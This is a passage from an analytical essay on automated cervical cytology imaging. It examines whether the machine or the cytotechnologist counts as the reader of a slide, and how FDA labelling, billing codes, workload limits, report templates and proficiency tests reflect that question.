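Reading the whole slide after the 22 fields would also cancel the imager's main advantage, because it takes longer than a full review alone. At five minutes a slide, Martin and colleagues' rereading would have taken about 280 hours, and it found one biopsy-confirmed case of CIN2. That woman had tested positive for HPV, so testing every woman for HPV would have flagged her without any rereading.

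## Who counts as the reader of the slide

When a cytotechnologist views 22 fields, marks none and reports a negative result, that result applies to the whole slide, although no person has looked at most of it. Who read the slide can plausibly be described in three ways. The person may have read it with a machine's help, the machine may have screened it and the person confirmed the outcome, or the two may have divided the reading, with the machine selecting the fields and the person interpreting the cells. American labels, billing codes and workload rules are inconsistent about which of these happened.

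### The person reads, with an aid

The ThinPrep imager never gives a result. The cytotechnologist makes every decision that goes into the report and can scan the rest of the slide at any time. A later version of the microscope controls displays a map of the 22 fields (Gutierrez, 2016, *Cytology Workload Issues*, FDA presentation). A cytotechnologist who stops after the last field can therefore tell which areas they haven't seen, and has chosen not to examine them.

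New York's laboratory rules fit this account. The New York State Department of Health limits the workload of people who perform "primary screening", whom it describes as examining "previously unevaluated" slides. An imager has already scanned many of those slides, so the state evidently doesn't count the scan as an evaluation.

An aid usually adds to what a person does, but the imager replaces the person's search of most of the slide. The person is free to look at the remaining fields but may not have done so. If a laboratory showed its staff 22 fields chosen at random, few people would accept a negative result based on them. A negative result based on the imager's 22 fields is acceptable only because the imager examined the other fields and ranked their contents lower, so the imager supplies part of the evidence for the result.

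### The machine screens, and the person confirms

Screening means going through a large amount of mostly normal material and picking out what deserves a closer look. When the fields on a slide look normal, only the imager has done this for the entire cell spot. According to Coding Ahead, Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, has had a billing description since 1999 for smears screened "by automated system with manual rescreening". On this account, the machine is the first reader and the cytotechnologist is the second.

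The ThinPrep imager gives the cytotechnologist no result to confirm. Unlike most screening tests, it doesn't separate positive results from negative ones, because it has no threshold below which it treats a slide as normal. Its ranking is relative, so a low-ranked cell may still be abnormal. If a slide has hundreds of abnormal cells, many of them will lie outside the 22 fields because others ranked higher.

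The cytotechnologist therefore infers that the unseen cells are normal, though neither the machine nor the person has classified them as normal. The inference is that if the most suspicious objects on the slide are harmless, the rest probably are too. This is reasonable when the ranking is good, but it fails when harmless objects rank above the abnormal cells and fill the selected fields.

Calling the person a confirmer also understates how much depends on them. In most of the misses researchers have reviewed, the machine had shown the reader abnormal cells and the reader had not flagged them. "Confirmer" fits FocalPoint better in one respect, because its score sorts slides, but nobody confirms its decision on the No Further Review group.

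### The reading is divided

Elsheikh and colleagues credit the imager's gains in detection largely to its ability to find small single cells and dark groups when they are sparse. Cytotechnologists can then concentrate on interpreting those cells instead of finding them. This is the best argument that the machine and the person divide the reading. This division matches the order of the work and explains why there are two kinds of error with different remedies.

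Locating cells and interpreting them overlap, though. The imager classifies some objects when it discards apparent debris, and the cytotechnologist still has to search within each field. By selecting the fields, the imager also determines which cells nobody will interpret.

With those qualifications, a ThinPrep slide reported negative from its fields is most accurately described as read jointly by the machine and a person. But when a suspicious field leads to a full manual review, a person examines the whole slide and decides the result, and the machine serves as an aid. Who read a slide therefore depends on whether it had a full manual review.

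### Two descriptions in one label

The FDA-approved labelling for the ThinPrep imager contains two of these accounts. Under intended use, Cytyc described the device as intended "to assist in primary cervical cancer screening", which means the person does the primary screening with the machine's help. Under limitations, it wrote that slides which undergo "primary automated screening" require "manual rescreening of the selected fields of view", so there the machine screens first and the person screens again.

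Hologic kept both descriptions in its 2021 instructions for the Integrated Imager, but changed "device" to "semi-automated device" and allowed pathologists, not only cytotechnologists, to rescreen.

The two passages have different purposes, which may explain the mismatch. The intended use defines what the company may sell the machine for. The limitation clearly requires someone to look at the selected fields before a laboratory reports a slide, whatever it calls that person's work. But "rescreening of the selected fields" is misleading because it suggests that a first reader has already assessed them. The person is the first to judge those fields, and most of the slide gets no second examination.

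The wording for Hologic's newer Genius system is more consistent. The FDA describes it as intended to aid in screening, and says it displays a gallery of selected objects beside an image of the whole cell spot. The classification text reproduced in Innolitics' *Genius Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius Cervical AI algorithm* describes software that selects areas "to facilitate interpretation by the reader", who is plainly a person. Public descriptions can be looser. Quest Diagnostics, a large American laboratory company, introduces Genius as a platform "to screen for cervical cancer".

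The choice of word can affect where the work may be done. In September 2025 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which enforces federal laboratory law, stopped allowing pathologists and cytologists to review digital images of cytology slides remotely. The American Society for Clinical Pathology (ASCP, 2026) reports that CMS bases this on a legal requirement that all cytology screening take place in the laboratory. CMS thus treats a person's examination of the images as screening, even if software has already scanned them. ASCP disputes this reading of the law and asked CMS in February 2026 to reconsider.

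### Billing codes

The procedure codes that American laboratories use to bill for liquid-based Pap tests distinguish between manual and automated screening. AAPC's *Choose Thin Prep Pap Codes by Screening Technique*, advice from an association of medical coders, explains that 88142 is for slides that a cytotechnologist evaluates without a computer. Find-A-Code's *Preventive medicine cervical dysplasia screening* lists the two automated codes, 88174 for "screening by system" and 88175 for screening by an automated system with "manual rescreening or review". All three codes require a physician's supervision.

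ICD10monitor's *Laboratory Question for the Week of August 19, 2019* (2019) defines manual rescreening as reassessing the entire slide and manual review as assessing cells or regions that an automated system has selected. By that definition, looking at 22 fields is a review, although Cytyc and Hologic call it rescreening in their labelling.

Because 88175 covers either activity, the bill doesn't show whether a person saw the whole slide. Code 88174 means that the system screened the slide without a manual review. Its wording fits a slide that a laboratory reports on FocalPoint's score alone, but not routine use of the ThinPrep imager, which always requires a person to view the fields.

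| How the laboratory read the slide | Who examined the area outside the fields | Matching code | Workload count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual reading without an imager | Person | 88142 | 1 |
| Selected fields only | Machine | 88175 | 0.5 |
| Selected fields, then the whole slide | Machine and person | 88175 | 1.5 |
| FocalPoint No Further Review | Machine | 88174 | None |

All the codes except 88142 attribute the screening to an automated system, even when a suspicious field has led a cytotechnologist to examine the whole slide. The codes exist to settle payment, so they are weak evidence of who read the slide. They do show that the American payment system treats the machine's scan as a form of screening, whereas New York's workload rules treat the slide as unevaluated until a person examines it.

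### What half a slide measures

The workload count comes closer to describing the person's share, but it took years to settle. *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* (Paxton, 2010) reports that the FDA originally set daily limits of 200 slides for the ThinPrep imager and 170 for FocalPoint GS. The manufacturers' instructions did not explain how to count a slide that needed both kinds of reading, and laboratories and inspectors counted differently. In July 2010 the FDA introduced the present values and brought both systems under the ordinary limit of 100 slides a day. It also warned laboratories not to treat that limit as a target.

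The values stand for time. An eight-hour day has 480 minutes, so at 100 slides a day each full review gets 4.8 minutes. Gutierrez therefore counts 2.4 minutes for a fields-only slide and 7.2 minutes for a slide that gets both readings. The average for the ThinPrep imager in the Dallas comparison was close to 2.4 minutes.

If the count measured how much of the slide a person saw, a fields-only slide would count as about a fifth or a quarter instead of a half. Paxton explains that laboratories could already count by area for some slides of other body fluids, treating a slide as half if the cells covered no more than half of the available surface. The FDA's values for imagers don't follow that logic, because the cells on a fields-only slide cover the same area as on any other slide.

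According to Paxton, some laboratory staff objected to counting the fields and the full review separately. They argued that a cytotechnologist who goes on to the whole slide already has an overall impression of it, so the two should count as one. The FDA's count assumes that the full review is a complete piece of work. That is safer, because if the two counted as one, a cytotechnologist would have an incentive to treat the full review as a brief follow-up to the fields.

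Ann Moriarty, who then chaired the cytopathology committee of the College of American Pathologists, told Paxton that nobody had rigorously worked out the formula or the original limit of 100. Gutierrez later proposed replacing the fixed values with personal ones. The imager would calculate them from each cytotechnologist's recent reading times, within a range based on a federal timing study of 102 cytotechnologists. This would measure human effort more precisely but still leave out the machine's part in the reading. Someone who rushes through the fields might also get a lower count, and so a higher slide limit, unless the range had a firm minimum.

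### What the report tells the doctor

The Bethesda System, which supplies the grades on the report, also covers automation. *The 2001 Bethesda System*, by Solomon, Davey and colleagues, recommended that the report on a slide scanned by computer include the instrument and "the automated review result". The IARC, the World Health Organization's cancer research agency, adds that the report should state whether the analysis worked correctly and whether anyone reviewed the glass slides.

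The request for a result makes sense for a machine that scores slides. AutoPap already did this when the Bethesda workshop met in 2001, but the FDA did not approve the ThinPrep imager until two years later. A laboratory using FocalPoint can report that a slide fell into the No Further Review group, while one using the ThinPrep imager can report only the device's name and whether the imaging succeeded.

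A later reporting template from the College of American Pathologists, *Protocol for the Reporting of Cervicovaginal Cytology Specimens* (Tabbara, Birdsong and colleagues, 2022), still has no entry for whether a person saw only the selected fields or the whole slide. It has entries for the imaging system, the computer-assisted device and the device's results, but all of these are optional. The committee recommends completing every available entry, though accreditation does not require using the template.

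New York is stricter about naming the method. An earlier state standard, quoted in the New York State Department of Health's *Crosswalk of adopted revisions to Cytopathology Standards* (2016), required laboratories to indicate any instrumented method they used. The 2016 guidance lists location guidance and slide profiling as examples. But a doctor who reads "location-guided screening" on a negative report can't tell which kind of examination the slide received.

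A woman who sees her report learns no more than the doctor does. "Negative" beside the name of an imager could easily suggest that a person checked the whole slide and a computer checked it again, which would be wrong for a fields-only slide. An accurate and easily understood report would say that a computer scanned the slide and a trained person examined the areas it selected.

It is less clear that doctors should also know which slides had a full review. Cytotechnologists usually do a full review because something looked odd, so doctors could be wrong to trust those negatives more. A woman whose slide was negative after a full review could be at higher risk than one whose fields were unremarkable. Without follow-up data on the two groups, doctors would have no sound way to use the information. The main reason for disclosure is to keep people from misunderstanding what a negative report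 is based on.

### What proficiency tests examine

American law requires everyone who reads Pap slides to take a periodic proficiency test, "to the extent practicable, under normal working conditions". Congress passed the requirement in 1988, but only one state had implemented such a test before 2005. The Cytology Education and Technology Consortium, which represents six professional societies, criticised the national version in *Scientific issues related to the cytology proficiency testing regulations* (2006). It objected, among other things, that the test did not account for location-guided screening, although a growing number of laboratories used it routinely and some had given up traditional screening of conventional smears.

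As the consortium described it in 2006, the test covered the reading of whole slides, not of selected fields. A cytotechnologist could spend all year deciding whether 22 fields justified a full review without ever being tested on that decision. The scoring came close to it in one way, because cytotechnologists got full credit for recognising that a slide was abnormal, without having to separate low-grade from high-grade changes. In guided reading, any abnormality is likewise enough to trigger a full review.

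Even as a test of whole-slide reading, the test can't measure much. The consortium proposed scoring for a ten-slide test, and under the rules it criticised, missing a single HSIL slide meant failure. If the set contains two HSIL slides, a cytotechnologist who misses one such slide in ten would get both right 81% of the time. One who misses twice as many would still get both right, and so pass, 64% of the time.

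A fair test also needs slides that are fairly easy. The consortium wanted each slide to be tried on many readers before it was used, and cited a programme that kept a slide only if at least 90% of participants put it in the right broad category. That programme rejected 17.6% of the ThinPrep slides that experts had graded HSIL. Excluding slides that competent people disagree on is sensible when someone's job is at stake, but it removes many of the slides that readers miss in practice. Moriarty told Paxton that proficiency testing uses the very best slides and doesn't identify people who perform badly in their daily work.

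A test of field reading would need slides that an imager had already processed, and the examinee should be free to stop after the selected fields or go on to the rest of the slide. Some slides should have only one or two abnormal fields, since readers are most likely to pass those as normal. A fair test would also have to score location errors separately. The consortium favoured testing whole laboratories instead of individuals, which would better suit a reading divided between machine and human because it would include the laboratory's machine and quality checks.

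### Whether search skill fades

A cytotechnologist who mostly reads selected fields gets less practice at searching a whole slide. People still need that skill to read slides the imager rejects, carry out full reviews and rescreen negative slides. If it declined, the checks on the machine would weaken.

No good evidence shows whether screening ability declines after years of field reading. The consortium wrote in 2006 that there was no evidence of screening ability deteriorating after a year, but it was arguing for a test every five years instead of annually and was referring to people who assess slides regularly. It cited no comparison of cytotechnologists before and after years of field reading. One author worked for TriPath, which made FocalPoint. MAVARIC can't show this either, because its laboratory kept reading slides manually throughout the trial.

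The amount of practice cytotechnologists get at searching whole slides varies widely between laboratories. At 75 slides a day, a cytotechnologist who fully reviews 15% of them searches about 11 whole slides, and one who fully reviews 3% searches about two. Even these full reviews differ somewhat from traditional screening, because the cytotechnologist has already seen something suspicious and knows roughly what to look for, whereas a manual reader starts with a slide that is probably normal and has no such clue.

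Quality-control rescreening offers better practice at whole-slide search, but in New York a cytotechnologist needs three years' experience to do it. Newer staff, who may have trained when imagers were already routine, therefore get the least practice. For them, the concern is whether they ever become good at whole-slide search, more than whether they lose the ability. The state requires laboratories to reassess staff every three months, instead of every six, during their first year with a semi-automated device. These reassessments check how well staff adapt to the imager, but they come too early to detect the loss of a skill that fades over several years.

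Researchers could run a fairly simple direct study by giving the same slides, without selected fields, to cytotechnologists from laboratories that rely on imagers and from laboratories that read manually, matched for training and years of experience. Testing the same people again after several years of field reading would be slower but more convincing, because laboratories that choose imagers may differ in other ways. Some slides would need to have few abnormal cells, because widespread abnormalities are easy to find.
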